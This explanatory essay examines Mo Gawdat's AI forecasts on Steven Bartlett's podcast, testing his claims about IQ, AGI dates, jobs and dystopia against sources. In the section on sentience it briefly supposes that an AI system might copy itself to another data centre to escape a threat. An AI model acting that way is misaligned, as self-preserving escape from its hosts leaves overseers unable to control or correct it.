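# Mo Gawdat on The Diary of a CEO: his forecast of an AI dystopia followed by a utopia

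## Who is Mo Gawdat, and how did these episodes reach so many people?

Mo Gawdat (born 1967) is an Egyptian author best known as the former chief business officer of Google X, the Google division that works on experimental technology such as self-driving cars. Since 2021 he has appeared six times on *The Diary of a CEO*, the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett's podcast. Three of those conversations, released on 1 June 2023, 4 August 2025 and 1 June 2026, were mainly about artificial intelligence. In them Gawdat forecasts 12 to 15 hard years, starting around 2027, which he blames on the people using AI. After that he expects abundance, once AI itself is in charge.

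Bartlett's titles present this forecast as the word of a Google insider, so it matters what Gawdat did there.

### Career and expertise

Gawdat studied civil engineering in Cairo and later took an MBA in the Netherlands. According to The Diary Of CEO's *EMERGENCY EPISODE* (2023), the notes to the first interview about AI, he began as a systems engineer at IBM Egypt, moved to the technology company NCR in Abu Dhabi, and then spent seven and a half years at Microsoft. He joined Google in 2007 to start its business in emerging markets, went to Google X in 2013 and left in 2018.

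By then he had a second career as an author. His son Ali died in 2014 after an appendix operation, and Gawdat's first book, *Solve for Happy* (2017), came from that loss. *Scary Smart* (2021) was his first book about AI. He returned to happiness and stress with *That Little Voice in Your Head* (2022) and *Unstressable* (2024, with Alice Law).

He gave his own account of the technical side in a 2023 interview with Bartlett. The fullest record is The Singju Post's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, a third-party transcript with a fair number of mishearings. Gawdat said that he wrote code well into his fifties and that a good part of Google's AI and robotics work sat inside Google X. His main story is about a "farm" of robotic arms that learned by trial and error to pick up children's toys. The farm was one floor below his office, and he used to walk past it thinking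 it would never work. One Friday an arm picked up a yellow ball. By Monday every arm could pick up every yellow ball, and he said this was when he decided to leave.

As a programmer and senior business executive who worked alongside AI researchers, Gawdat is a well-placed witness, but his own posts at Google were commercial, and his publications are popular books, not AI research. This shows a little in his explanation of how machines learn. He described one program making random variants, a second testing them, and the best variants going back for another round. This is a fair description of evolutionary search, which he said belonged to the early days. Language models such as ChatGPT learn differently. The training process measures the error in each prediction and adjusts billions of numerical weights to reduce it.

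His background is relevant to the first half of his forecast, which is about what companies and governments will do with a powerful tool. It is much less relevant to the second half, which depends on how a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field) would choose to behave.

### Six appearances

Bartlett, who built the marketing company Social Chain and invests on the BBC programme *Dragons' Den*, launched the podcast in 2017 as a show about entrepreneurship. Gawdat first appeared as an authority on happiness. The table lists all six episodes, with shortened titles and the products promoted in the episode notes.

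| Date | Title | Length | Promoted in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2021 | The Happiness Expert That Made 51 Million People Happier | 1 h 59 min | *Scary Smart*, then new |
| 19 May 2022 | Happiness Expert Returns | 2 h 13 min | *That Little Voice in Your Head*, then new |
| 1 June 2023 | EMERGENCY EPISODE: Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out | 1 h 56 min | *Scary Smart* |
| 25 April 2024 | 80% Of Illness Is Linked To One Thing! | 2 h 56 min | *Unstressable*, due two weeks later |
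| 4 August 2025 | The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven | 2 h 36 min | *Scary Smart*; Emma Love Matchmaking |
| 1 June 2026 | Tech Whistleblower: You Only Have 3 Years Left | 2 h 2 min | *Alive*, due in October 2026 |

Gawdat's first episode, The Diary Of CEO's *The Happiness Expert That Made 51 Million People Happier* (2021), came out within weeks of *Scary Smart*, but Bartlett steered it towards happiness. On Gawdat's third visit, in 2023, Bartlett admitted that before the first interview he had told his researchers to avoid artificial intelligence and prepare questions on happiness, "because everyone cares about that". The second episode, The Diary Of CEO's *Happiness Expert Returns* (2022), also kept to happiness and relationships. The fourth, The Diary Of CEO's *Mo Gawdat* (2024), was about stress, with a chapter of about 17 minutes on AI.

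The news about AI had changed by June 2023. ChatGPT was six months old, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google to speak about the dangers, and Elon Musk and others had signed an open letter asking for a pause in development. Gawdat also already had an audience. Bartlett told him that their first conversation had been the most shared podcast episode on Apple in the United Kingdom in 2022.

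### Audience and press coverage

The only firm figure for an individual episode is for the 2026 interview. Summify's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), a page on a site that summarises online videos, showed 4,465,562 YouTube views on 12 July 2026, six weeks after release. Summify's pages for the earlier interviews, *Ex-Google Officer Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!* and *Ex-Google Exec (WARNING): The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell*, carry no view counts, so we can't tell from them whether his audience grew. A view also doesn't mean that someone watched the full two hours, and the YouTube total excludes people who listened on audio platforms.

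The numbers are better for the podcast as a whole. Its YouTube channel had seven million subscribers in December 2024, according to the BBC's *Steven Bartlett sharing harmful health misinformation in Diary of CEO podcast*. It was getting about 15 million views a month, up from nine million a month before the show turned towards health topics. Spotify ranked the show second in the world and sixth in the United States for 2026. Any guest therefore has a very large potential audience.

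Press coverage then brought the 2025 interview to more people. Two days after its release, the business magazine *Fortune* published Burleigh's *AI is gutting workforces* (2025), which reported Gawdat's claims about jobs. Burleigh included similar statements by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and mentioned job cuts at companies including Duolingo and Klarna. She asked Gawdat for comment but quoted nobody who disagreed with him. Red Hot Cyber's *Artificial intelligence will overwhelm us!* (2025) repeated the warning a day later.

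Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* went further and added its own examples: sexualised images from Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, a 456 per cent rise in cryptocurrency scams reported by the firm TRM Labs, and American officials' use of AI to monitor immigrants' social media accounts. These are relevant to Gawdat's general point that people will use AI badly, but not to the headline's claim that a dystopia will begin in 2027 and last 15 years. *Gizmodo* quoted no critic either. Readers who saw the forecast in several outlets that week were seeing reports of the same interview.

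In June 2026, the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also included Gawdat's latest warning. OECD's *Ex-Google X Executive Warns of Imminent Global Disruption from AI* (2026) classed it as an "AI hazard". This time an AI system wrote both the summary and the reasons for the classification, and the page carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the organisation's views. According to the summary, artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work) could arrive by 2027. One day earlier, Bartlett's team had advertised the interview with the claim that AGI was already here.

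Gawdat was still attracting press coverage in late 2026. In September, a Greek technology site reported his prediction that the world will be unrecognisable by the end of 2027 (Βλαχάκης, 2026, *Mo Gawdat*). *Mo Gawdat Calls for Rethinking Education in Age of AI* (Kemelova, 2026) covered him in Kazakhstan on 2 December.

### "Emergency", "finally" and "whistleblower"

The word "emergency" in the 2023 title was Bartlett's. When he asked at the start whether AI was an emergency, Gawdat answered, "I don't like the word. It is an urgency." Gawdat said panic would lead people to repeat the mistakes of the Covid pandemic. Bartlett kept returning to the word. He said he had been reading, in *Harvard Business Review* and elsewhere, about companies that notice a new competitor too late, and that one of the first pieces of advice was to "stage a crisis", because people otherwise carry on as before.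 When he raised it again later, Gawdat conceded that the situation was "beyond an emergency" but still refused to call it a panic.

Bartlett had some grounds for this, having passed over the subject in 2021 because he thought nobody cared. But the advice he cited is meant for a manager who already knows the threat is real and needs to get the staff moving. It doesn't help a listener, who sees only the capital letters, work out whether the threat is real. Bartlett also acknowledged that the same material energises some people, confuses others and terrifies the rest. The alarm also served to promote the podcast. He opened by calling this probably the most important episode he had ever recorded, then immediately asked viewers to subscribe.

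The claim that Gawdat "finally speaks out" is wrong, because he had published a book on the dangers of AI two years before, and Bartlett's own programme had promoted it. The notes in The Diary Of CEO's *The Happiness Expert That Made 51 Million People Happier* mention that working on AI had scared him, and Summify's *The Happiness Expert That Made 51 Million People Happier* lists AI as an "existential challenge" among that conversation's main points. By August 2026, the title Summify showed for the 2023 video no longer included "Emergency Episode" or "Finally".

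The 2026 label, "Tech Whistleblower", is no better. A whistleblower discloses wrongdoing, or information that an organisation has kept hidden. Gawdat had left Google eight years earlier, and in 2023 he spoke warmly of his former colleagues and called its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, "a wonderful human being". Judging by Summify's summary, he spent the 2026 interview making arguments and forecasts about jobs, war and concentrated power, and giving his opinions on OpenAI, Palantir and Anthropic. The closest he came to a disclosure was saying that the intelligence inside the laboratories is "unbelievable", and the summary mentions no document, incident or named system in connection with that remark.

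The description "ex-Google exec" is accurate, but "expert" deserves some caution. Bartlett's team billed Gawdat as a "Happiness Expert" in 2021 and 2022 and as an "AI Expert" in 2026.

### Criticism of the podcast's standards

The most detailed criticism of the programme concerns health, not AI. For a December 2024 investigation, the BBC looked at 23 health-related episodes released between April and November of that year, picked out 15 with potentially harmful claims, and checked those with four medical experts. It counted an average of 14 harmful claims in each, including that a ketogenic diet can treat cancer in place of proven treatment, and found that Bartlett offered little or no challenge. Because the BBC chose the 15 for their doubtful content, the average does not describe the podcast in general. Gawdat's episode on stress came out in that period, but the BBC's article does not mention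 him. *Doctor makes misleading Covid vaccine claims on Diary of a CEO podcast*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, separately identifies two misleading claims about vaccines in an interview with the cardiologist Aseem Malhotra.

Flight Studio, Bartlett's production company, replied that it researches its guests thoroughly and offers them freedom of expression, and that the show airs a range of voices, including some the team disagrees with. It also objected that the BBC had reviewed a small share of the show's nearly 400 guests and used them to build a "broader, partial narrative", as The London Economic reported. Bartlett broke no broadcasting rule, since the British regulator Ofcom does not cover podcasts.

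The criticism applies only in part to the 2023 interview about AI, in which Bartlett challenged some of Gawdat's proposals but very few of his factual claims. When Gawdat proposed taxing AI businesses at 98 per cent, Bartlett replied that developers would move to Dubai, and Gawdat conceded, "Did I ever say we have an answer to this?" But when Gawdat said that AI systems are sentient, Bartlett told listeners that sentient "means alive" (it usually means able to feel) and soon moved on.

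### Commercial interests

Gawdat judges AI companies by their incentives. He told Bartlett in 2023 that every line of AI code is written "to beat the other guy". His own financial incentives can be examined in the same way. Four of his six appearances fell close to the publication of a new book, and the episode notes for the other two linked to his book *Scary Smart*.

Gawdat's latest book is *Alive* (2026), which Pan Macmillan announced as a £22 hardback for 15 October 2026. The bookshop listing predates publication, so it does not confirm that the book came out on time. An Australian retailer listed the e-book, *Alive* (2027), for 2 March 2027. Gawdat wrote the book alongside an AI character called Trixie. In 2023 he told Bartlett that he could produce two books in one summer with ChatGPT but might well not, because he had lost interest in competing "in this capitalist world".

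His other venture is a matchmaking business, Emma.Love. The notes in The Diary Of CEO's *Ex-Google Exec (Mo Gawdat) on AI* (2025) link to it, and those in The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026) name him as co-founder. This interest is more closely related to his argument than the books are, because he tells audiences that human connection will keep its value as AI takes over other work, and his company sells introductions. He was already making that argument in 2023, two years before the business appeared in the notes, so the company may well have followed from the belief.

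Bartlett has a larger stake. He told *The Times* in 2024 that he expected the podcast to bring in £20 million that year, mostly from advertising. Replit, a company that sells AI tools for writing software, was one of the two sponsors of the 2025 interview, in which Gawdat dismissed the idea that AI will create new jobs as "100% crap".

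## What did the 2023 emergency episode predict, and how have its predictions fared?

In the 2023 episode, Gawdat argued that nobody would stop AI, that it would become far more intelligent than people, and that people would do serious harm with it along the way. He calls these claims "inevitables", a term from *Scary Smart*. His general predictions have held up much better than the dates and numbers he attached to them.

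### The race that nobody can leave

The first inevitable is that AI will not be stopped, because people don't trust each other to stop. In The Singju Post's transcript, Gawdat paraphrases Sundar Pichai's response to the open letter asking for a pause: Pichai can't stop, because if rivals carry on, Google loses. Gawdat adds that even if someone forced Meta to stop, it might continue in secret, and a 14-year-old could still be writing code in a garage. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped.

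The second inevitable is that AI will become significantly smarter than us. The third is that bad things will happen, and here he was not thinking of killer robots. Bartlett had just described two convincing AI-made songs in the rapper Drake's voice, and Gawdat asked what life looks like "when you no longer need Drake". He expected the first serious trouble within three or four years, from people using AI. (A fourth inevitable, that AI will choose abundance, supports his utopia.)

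Bartlett brought up J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and Gawdat agreed that this was "an Oppenheimer moment". Gawdat said Oppenheimer went ahead because someone else would have done it otherwise, and that AI developers now reason the same way. He suggested stopping, arguing that nobody needs a better video editor. Bartlett, answering as a rival media company, said he would use the pause to train an AI, replace half his team, raise his profits and buy Gawdat's firm. Gawdat didn't dispute this. He also thought AI was a harder problem than nuclear weapons, because people still decide whether to use those weapons but can regulate AI only until it is smarter than they are.

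The companies did not pause, so the core of the argument has held. But "inevitable" is too strong, because rivals can escape a prisoner's dilemma if they can check on each other and punish cheating. In The Diary of a CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), Gawdat himself gave two examples of rivals cooperating, agreements to limit nuclear weapons and the physics laboratory CERN, which he said no nation could have built alone. The teenager in the garage is also a weak example, because he can use a leading model but would need a large data centre to train one.

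In one viral clip from the episode, Gawdat complained about past decisions. He compared AI to Tetris, where one badly placed block makes the rest of the game harder. "We always said, don't put them on the open internet," he told Bartlett, and don't teach them to code or let agents work with them until we know what we are releasing. Agents, which are programs that act without a person directing each step, worried him because they could prompt a model two million times an hour, while a person might do it 200 times a day.

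By 2025 he was blaming Sam Altman, who had argued that releasing AI early lets society learn from its mistakes. Gawdat dismissed this as public relations. Altman's argument has some merit, since faults do less harm if they are found while systems are weak, but it doesn't address the race that a popular release can start. The phrase "we always said" also overstates how much agreement there was. GitHub, for example, had been selling Copilot, an AI tool that writes code, since June 2022.

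### Does the yellow ball show that AI is sentient?

Gawdat told the story of the robot arm and the yellow ball partly to show how fast machines learn. He also concluded from it that "there is a sentience to them", because nobody had told the arm how to pick up the ball.

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Google researchers that closely resembles the one Gawdat describes. They ran between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time and collected more than 800,000 grasp attempts over two months. Gawdat's timescales are shorter, and they vary. In 2023 he said that one arm succeeded on a Friday and all of them by Monday. He told the journalist Rifkind that all the arms could do it the next day. International Business Times quoted him as saying "we had those things for a week". He may have seen a different experiment, or the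 last days of a long one.

The researchers trained a neural network to estimate, from a camera image and a proposed movement, the chance that the movement would end in a successful grasp. On each attempt the arm moved, closed its gripper and recorded whether it had caught anything, and the network learned from that record. To choose a movement, the controller used the network to score 64 candidates, kept the best six, generated 64 more like them, and did this for three rounds. It could repeat the whole process two to five times a second.

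Gawdat is right that nobody programmed the exact motion, but people chose the goal, defined success and wrote the procedure for improving. Levine and colleagues also trained one network on the attempts of all the arms. This could explain what Gawdat saw on the Monday, because engineers can load an improved network onto every arm at once.

None of this requires the arm to feel anything, and a program can reduce its errors without experiencing pain or pleasure. A spam filter also learns distinctions that nobody wrote down for it. Gawdat avoids this objection by redefining sentience as engaging in life with free will and awareness, and fear as the judgement that a future moment is less safe than the present one. By that definition, flood-forecasting software would count as afraid whenever it predicted a flood. His practical concern doesn't depend on feelings, though, because a system might copy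 itself to another data centre to avoid a threat whether or not it felt fear.

AI could be sentient even if a particular argument for it is bad, and experts disagree about whether it is. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with leading scientific theories of consciousness. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but found no obvious technical barrier to building one that would be. Geoffrey Hinton has said he thinks AI is already conscious. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, while Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, as Business Standard reported in October 2026.

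### An IQ of 1,600

Gawdat told Bartlett that ChatGPT had an IQ of 155, compared with 160 for Einstein and about 210 for the smartest person alive. He said GPT-4 was ten times smarter than its predecessor, so another tenfold improvement would mean an IQ of 1,600, perhaps within months.

The 155 probably comes from Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, in which the Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT five of the eleven parts of a standard adult test, all verbal: vocabulary, similarities, comprehension, general knowledge and arithmetic. ChatGPT did extremely well on them but then failed an easy riddle that asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children.

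An IQ score shows where a person ranks in a human population. Psychologists set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about one person in 8,000 reaches 155. The test's American reference sample had only 2,450 people, so even that score is at the edge of what the test can measure. About one person in nine trillion would reach 210, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. An IQ of 1,600 would be 100 standard deviations above average, where there are no people to rank against.

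Multiplying the scores makes no sense either. An IQ of zero doesn't mean zero intelligence, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with 70, and a system "ten times smarter" than Einstein does not have ten times his score. Warne (2025), in *ChatGPT’s IQ*, objects more broadly that these tests measure human reasoning, so anyone who scores ChatGPT on them misunderstands what IQ is. Warne, who works for a company that sells IQ tests, adds that ChatGPT predicts text and doesn't truly reason. That is hard to maintain after AI's recent results in mathematics, but the objection to the scores holds even if ChatGPT does reason.

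The IQ figures still grew in later episodes. In the 2025 episode, Gawdat said that he was already "borrowing" 50 to 80 IQ points from AI, might borrow 4,000 in three years, and would have little to add once AI reached an IQ of 60,000. The Diary Of A CEO advertised the 2026 episode with a "400-point IQ boost". His underlying idea, which doesn't depend on IQ scores, is that differences between people will matter less when everyone has the same powerful assistant. This is plausible if everyone does have the same assistant.

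Benchmarks are a better measure of progress because they specify the tasks and count the correct answers. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Models are less reliable on simple tasks than these scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and small variations. Most errors were in visual perception. Gawdat was right to expect very fast progress, but a single number can't describe the ability of a system that can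 do research mathematics and still misread a simple picture.

### How the dated forecasts did

| Forecast in June 2023 | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will redefine the world | 2025 or 2026 | Too vague to score, though AI has changed programming and mathematics a great deal |
| GPT-5 could arrive "within a few months" | Late 2023 | Wrong: OpenAI released it in August 2025, 26 months later |
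| Governments will need a furlough scheme for AI, like the one for Covid | June 2024 | Wrong: no government is known to have started one |
| Bartlett will interview an AI on the podcast | June 2025 | Apparently wrong, though by August 2025 his companies were testing AI replacements for him |
| Mass job losses, in "a year" or perhaps seven | 2024 to 2030 | Still open |
| People will be on an island, hiding or at leisure | About 2037 | Still open |
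| AI will be a billion times smarter than us | 2045 | Still open, with no agreed way to measure it |

Gawdat's forecasts with short deadlines did badly. He hedged the one about GPT-5, and the bet about Bartlett was half a joke, but he said plainly that he expected the furlough. The billion-fold forecast would require intelligence to double about every nine months from 2023 to 2045. Nobody can count those doublings the way engineers count doublings of computing power, because there is no suitable unit of intelligence.

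His best forecast, which had no date, was that AI would "very soon" find things people had never known, though he said ChatGPT could not yet produce anything truly new. AI has since made such a discovery. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in papers dated 4 December 2026.

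### When did he expect AGI?

In the 2025 episode, Gawdat recalled saying in 2023 that AGI would arrive in 2027, and he moved the date to "2026, latest". Later in the episode he said, "I've always said AGI is 25-26". The transcript of the 2023 episode contains no date for AGI, so if he did say 2027 that year, he said it elsewhere. By June 2026, The Diary Of A CEO was announcing that AGI "has already arrived".

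That last step was smaller than it looks, because in 2025 he had already told Bartlett that "my AGI has already happened". He meant that AI was better than him at everything he could do, which is a much lower standard than matching people in general at nearly all mental work.

Two founders of Google DeepMind still place AGI in the future. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities, expects it within two to three years, which would be 2028 or 2029. In November, Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent, according to Digg. Both men lead a company that benefits when people expect AGI soon. Their dates are only a few years from Gawdat's, and much of that gap comes from different definitions of AGI.

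### His remedies, and Bartlett's objections

Gawdat's main proposal in 2023 was a 98 per cent tax on businesses that use AI. It would slow development a little and raise money for people who lost their jobs, or for research on controlling AI. Bartlett objected that developers would move to Dubai, and that a country acting alone would hand the benefits to Silicon Valley. Gawdat lowered the rate to "70, 80" during the exchange, and replied that countries without the tax would run short of money because the gains would have gone to businesses rather than people.

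He also pointed out that companies would avoid the tax by calling their AI something else, such as "advanced technological progress". He never said whether the tax would fall on sales or profits, and a tax on profits collects nothing from a company that is losing money. The larger problem is his own first inevitable. If no company can risk slowing down alone, no country can easily risk making its companies slow down, and he conceded that this was "the same prisoner's dilemma".

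He also wanted the tax to help pay for a universal basic income (UBI), a regular state payment to everyone, which he thought countries would need much sooner than people expected. By 2025 he doubted that UBI would last, because he thought the owners of the machines would see no reason to keep paying people who produced nothing.

He wanted the public to protest as well and demand that governments act in their interest. Bartlett doubted that people would put a distant danger ahead of their immediate needs. He described an anonymous poll in which most people said they would take $1,000 even if it put as much carbon into the air as a year of private jet flights. Gawdat recommended that investors back ethical AI. When Bartlett asked why it would pay better, Gawdat cited Google's "toothbrush test", by which a product that solves a real problem for a billion people, twice a day, will make a lot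 of money. But that test measures how useful a product is, not how ethical, and social media passes it easily even though Gawdat blames it for making people lonelier.

Gawdat told people without children to "maybe wait a couple of years" for more certainty before having any. When Bartlett asked whether this was because of AI, Gawdat said it was bigger than that, and described a "perfect storm" that included the economy, geopolitics and climate change. Yet moments earlier he had said that AI was no more certain to threaten him than a car was to hit him on his way out. The two years ended in June 2025, and two months later he told Bartlett that 12 to 15 bad years were coming and that there was "no escaping that". Anyone who had followed the advice had gained no certainty, and for some people a two-year delay makes it harder to have children.

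## Why does he expect a dystopia from 2027, and does the evidence support it?

In the 2025 episode of The Diary of a CEO, Gawdat said the first signs of the dystopia had appeared in 2024, more would follow in 2026, and 2027 would bring "a clear slip". He put its length at "exactly" 12 to 15 years, so counting from 2027, it would end between 2039 and 2042.

His dates vary more than "exactly" suggests. Earlier in the same conversation, he counted the 12 to 15 years from 2025 and said the dystopia had already started. Near the end, he expected a total utopia in 10 to 15 years. An automated summary of the 2026 episode of The Diary Of A CEO includes forecasts of a decade of dystopia and of a utopia for those who survive until 2038. The summary is unreliable because it mistakes Bartlett for a second former Google executive and credits him with some of Gawdat's forecasts.

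When Bartlett asked why the slip would come in 2027, Gawdat answered with a theory of war. He said that lenders profit most when governments borrow to fight, and that weapons lose their accounting value over 10 to 30 years. He had worked out with his AI, Trixie, that the current American arsenal cost 24 to 26 trillion dollars, and he concluded that many wars are a way to use up old weapons and sell new ones. Bartlett objected that lenders can't declare war, and suggested that leaders want status more than money. Depreciation also doesn't make war necessary, because an army replaces old weapons whether or not it has fired them. Nothing in the theory explains why the slip would come in 2027.

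### What changed after 2023

Gawdat had already made much of this forecast in the 2023 episode. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he expected people to be hiding "from what humans are doing with the machines", and he expected the machines to improve things in the 2040s. But he said people had a very good chance of a better result if they engaged with the problem, and otherwise faced "very unfamiliar territory" until the end of the 2040s.

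By 2025 he had dropped the condition. He said he used to believe people could change course, but now thought there was "no escaping" a short-term dystopia. The new forecast is more hopeful in one respect, because the bad period ends seven to ten years earlier.

Minutes later he said that changing this was "completely within our hands", a remark Gizmodo also quoted. The two statements are compatible if he means that people could prevent the dystopia but won't, and he did add that humanity lacks the awareness to do it. But he is guessing how people will behave, so "no escaping" is too strong. He later weakened the claim himself, saying that he was begging to be wrong and that the loss of jobs becomes a dystopia only "if humanity manages it badly".

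He also never said how anyone would recognise the slip into dystopia. He defined a dystopia as adverse circumstances that might escalate beyond our control, which would also describe the start of the Covid pandemic. Without a threshold, such as a level of unemployment, people could still disagree in 2028 about whether the slip had happened.

### FACE RIPS

Gawdat uses the acronym FACE RIPS for what he expects to change: freedom, accountability, connection and equality, economics, reality, innovation and business, and power. Power comes first in his argument because he thinks a struggle over it will take away people's freedom.

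He expects AI to concentrate power at the top. He said a good hunter with a spear could feed a tribe for a few extra days, while a good farmer, who relied mostly on the soil, could feed it for a season and gained an estate. Factories later made millionaires, and computer networks made billionaires. In each case the reward depended more on the tool than on the person's skill, so he expects the owners of AI platforms to become richer still, with the first new trillionaire before 2030.

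Cheap technology meanwhile gives power to people who had little. His example was the Houthis in Yemen, who could attack a warship worth hundreds of millions of dollars with a $3,000 drone. By 2026 he was warning of autonomous weapons that cost about $20,000 each, according to the summary of The Diary Of A CEO interview. At that price, $50 billion would buy 2.5 million of them. Gawdat thinks that people at the top will respond with surveillance and forced compliance because they will no longer be sure where the next threat will come from.

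This is a plausible motive, but governments have faced cheap weapons before, and how far they restricted freedom depended on their courts and elections as well as their fears. AI models that anyone can download reduce the platform owners' control, but they also give powerful tools to more people, including attackers. Gawdat mentioned a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that he said did the job for a thirtieth of the cost and could run on a computer with no internet connection.

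His evidence on **freedom** was mostly personal. He said his bank stops his account every six weeks and asks for another document, which he blamed on his ethnicity, and that American border officials would probably question him about the interview. These complaints are about discrimination and politics and aren't evidence about AI, although AI does make it cheaper to check everyone. His point about AI agents is better. If an agent books your flights, you may never notice that it chose British Airways over Emirates because somebody earned a commission. This could happen without any bad intent on the AI's part if a seller is willing to pay for the recommendation.

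Gawdat called accountability the problem with the world today. He said nobody can hold AI developers or political leaders to account, and gave the example of Donald Trump's tariffs, introduced without consulting Congress. But the US Court of International Trade had ruled against most of those tariffs in May 2025, more than two months before the episode came out, though they stayed in force during the appeal. So a court could hold Trump to account, but slowly, which is a weakness when AI changes every few months.

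He also said that Sundar Pichai is "liable by law" to keep advancing AI for Google's shareholders. But the pressure on Pichai is mainly commercial, since American company law lets a board choose a slower release if it decides that is better for the company in the long run.

Gawdat said less about the other parts. On **connection**, he had predicted in 2023 that some people would prefer artificial partners to human ones. On **equality**, he expects the middle class to disappear and everyone outside the richest 1 per cent to become a "peasant". On **reality**, he worries about fakes and wants governments to make people label AI-generated content. He also praised a Danish proposal to give people copyright over their own face and voice.

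Under **innovation**, his main concern is AI that improves AI. He cited AlphaEvolve, a Google system that combines language models with evolutionary search to improve programs. Gawdat thought it had improved Google's AI infrastructure by about 8 per cent, though he asked not to be quoted on the number. Google DeepMind (2025) gives a much smaller figure, reporting that a scheduling method AlphaEvolve discovered recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google Cloud adds that AlphaEvolve made one component of the Gemini model 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

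Gawdat's figure was therefore about eleven times too high. Even 0.7 per cent is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, as he said, but he was using the example to argue that an "intelligence explosion" is coming, and that argument depends on the size of the gain. A 1 per cent saving shortens a hundred days of training by one day. An explosion would need each round of improvements to make the next round bigger or faster. Google's figures date from May 2025, and AI does more of the laboratories' research now, so we can't use them to judge how fast the process runs today.

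### How he gets from AI to mass unemployment

The **economics** part of the acronym is mostly about jobs, and Gawdat's first example is his own company. He said that he, another engineer and "a lot of AIs" were building the matchmaking service Emma.Love, and that it would once have needed 350 developers. His estimate varies between reports. In September 2026, Βλαχάκης reported him saying 400 engineers and four years, while the summary of the 2026 episode mentions 100 employees. The example shows that a small team can now build more, but it doesn't show how many workers AI has displaced, because nobody lost a job at Emma.Love and Gawdat might never have started it without AI.

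He then described an "era of augmented intelligence", in which people do their jobs with help from AI, followed by an "era of machine mastery", in which AI does the whole job. Employers can cut staff even in the first era. Gawdat imagined a call centre that lets AI handle the first part of each enquiry and so needs 1,800 agents instead of 2,000. He admitted that he had made up the numbers, but said society needs to think about the other 200.

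Bartlett tested this against the example of his three assistants. He said AI might take over their scheduling and flight bookings, but then he would ask them to do other things, such as finding out what was wrong with his sick dog. Gawdat agreed, and asked whether Bartlett would still need all three or only two.

Gawdat expected office workers to lose their jobs first, because everything they produce is words or designs. He thought robots would need another four or five years before they could replace manual workers as effectively as AI was already replacing office workers, and factories would then need time to build enough of them. The best people in each field would keep their jobs longest. If AI can design a villa from a short description, a few excellent architects might still find clients who want their judgement, but most would not.

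Gawdat next argued that job losses would reduce demand. When Bartlett suggested that people would always want human connection, and mentioned the breathwork retreats his girlfriend runs, Gawdat asked who pays for them. If the customers are accountants who lose their jobs, the retreats lose their customers. He said consumption makes up 62 per cent of the American economy. The official figure is closer to 68 per cent, which makes his point slightly stronger.

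Governments could replace the lost wages with universal basic income (UBI), which Gawdat called for in 2023. But he now expects the owners of AI to push the payments down, perhaps to zero, because the recipients produce nothing. He compared the result to *Elysium*, a film in which the rich have left everyone else behind on Earth. He also imagined a cheaper form of UBI in which people spend 23 hours a day asleep in a small room, living other lives through a headset. He called this creepy, and later "the most humane way" of handling UBI.

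Gawdat said Henry Kissinger had called people without work "the eaters", to show how the powerful might regard them. He gave no source and the attribution remains unverified, but his argument about UBI doesn't depend on it. Conspiracy Watch, a French organisation that monitors conspiracy theories, notes that several invented quotations circulate under Kissinger's name, though its example is a remark about Greece. The Nazis called disabled people "useless eaters". Gawdat also described Kissinger as a military figure, though he was best known as a diplomat.

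Gawdat's dystopia would require people to lose their political power as well as their wages. Retired people also live on state payments without producing anything for an employer, but governments find pensions hard to cut because pensioners vote. His fear is more realistic in a country where the government depends on a few AI companies for revenue, as some governments depend on oil, and can therefore ignore its citizens.

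His explanation of profit is also flawed. He says capitalism is "all about" labour arbitrage, paying a worker one dollar and selling the work for two. If that were the only source of profit, a company without workers couldn't make any. Yet he expects the owners of automated companies to become richer than anyone in history. Their profits would have to come from owning scarce things, such as data centres and land, so his comparison with the farmer and the soil explains them better than labour arbitrage.

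### Cheaper coal and new jobs

Bartlett's main reply was the example of the steam engine. He said people had feared for the coal industry, but demand for coal rose sharply because cheaper power gave people more uses for trains. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it in 1865. Bartlett thought software might follow the same pattern, with fewer developers for each program but far more programs.

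Gawdat called the idea that AI will create new jobs "absolute crap". When Bartlett asked how he could be so sure, Gawdat said he wasn't sure about anything, then added "my belief is it is 100% crap", which Burleigh quoted in *Fortune*. Gawdat challenged Bartlett to name one new job that AI or a robot couldn't do.

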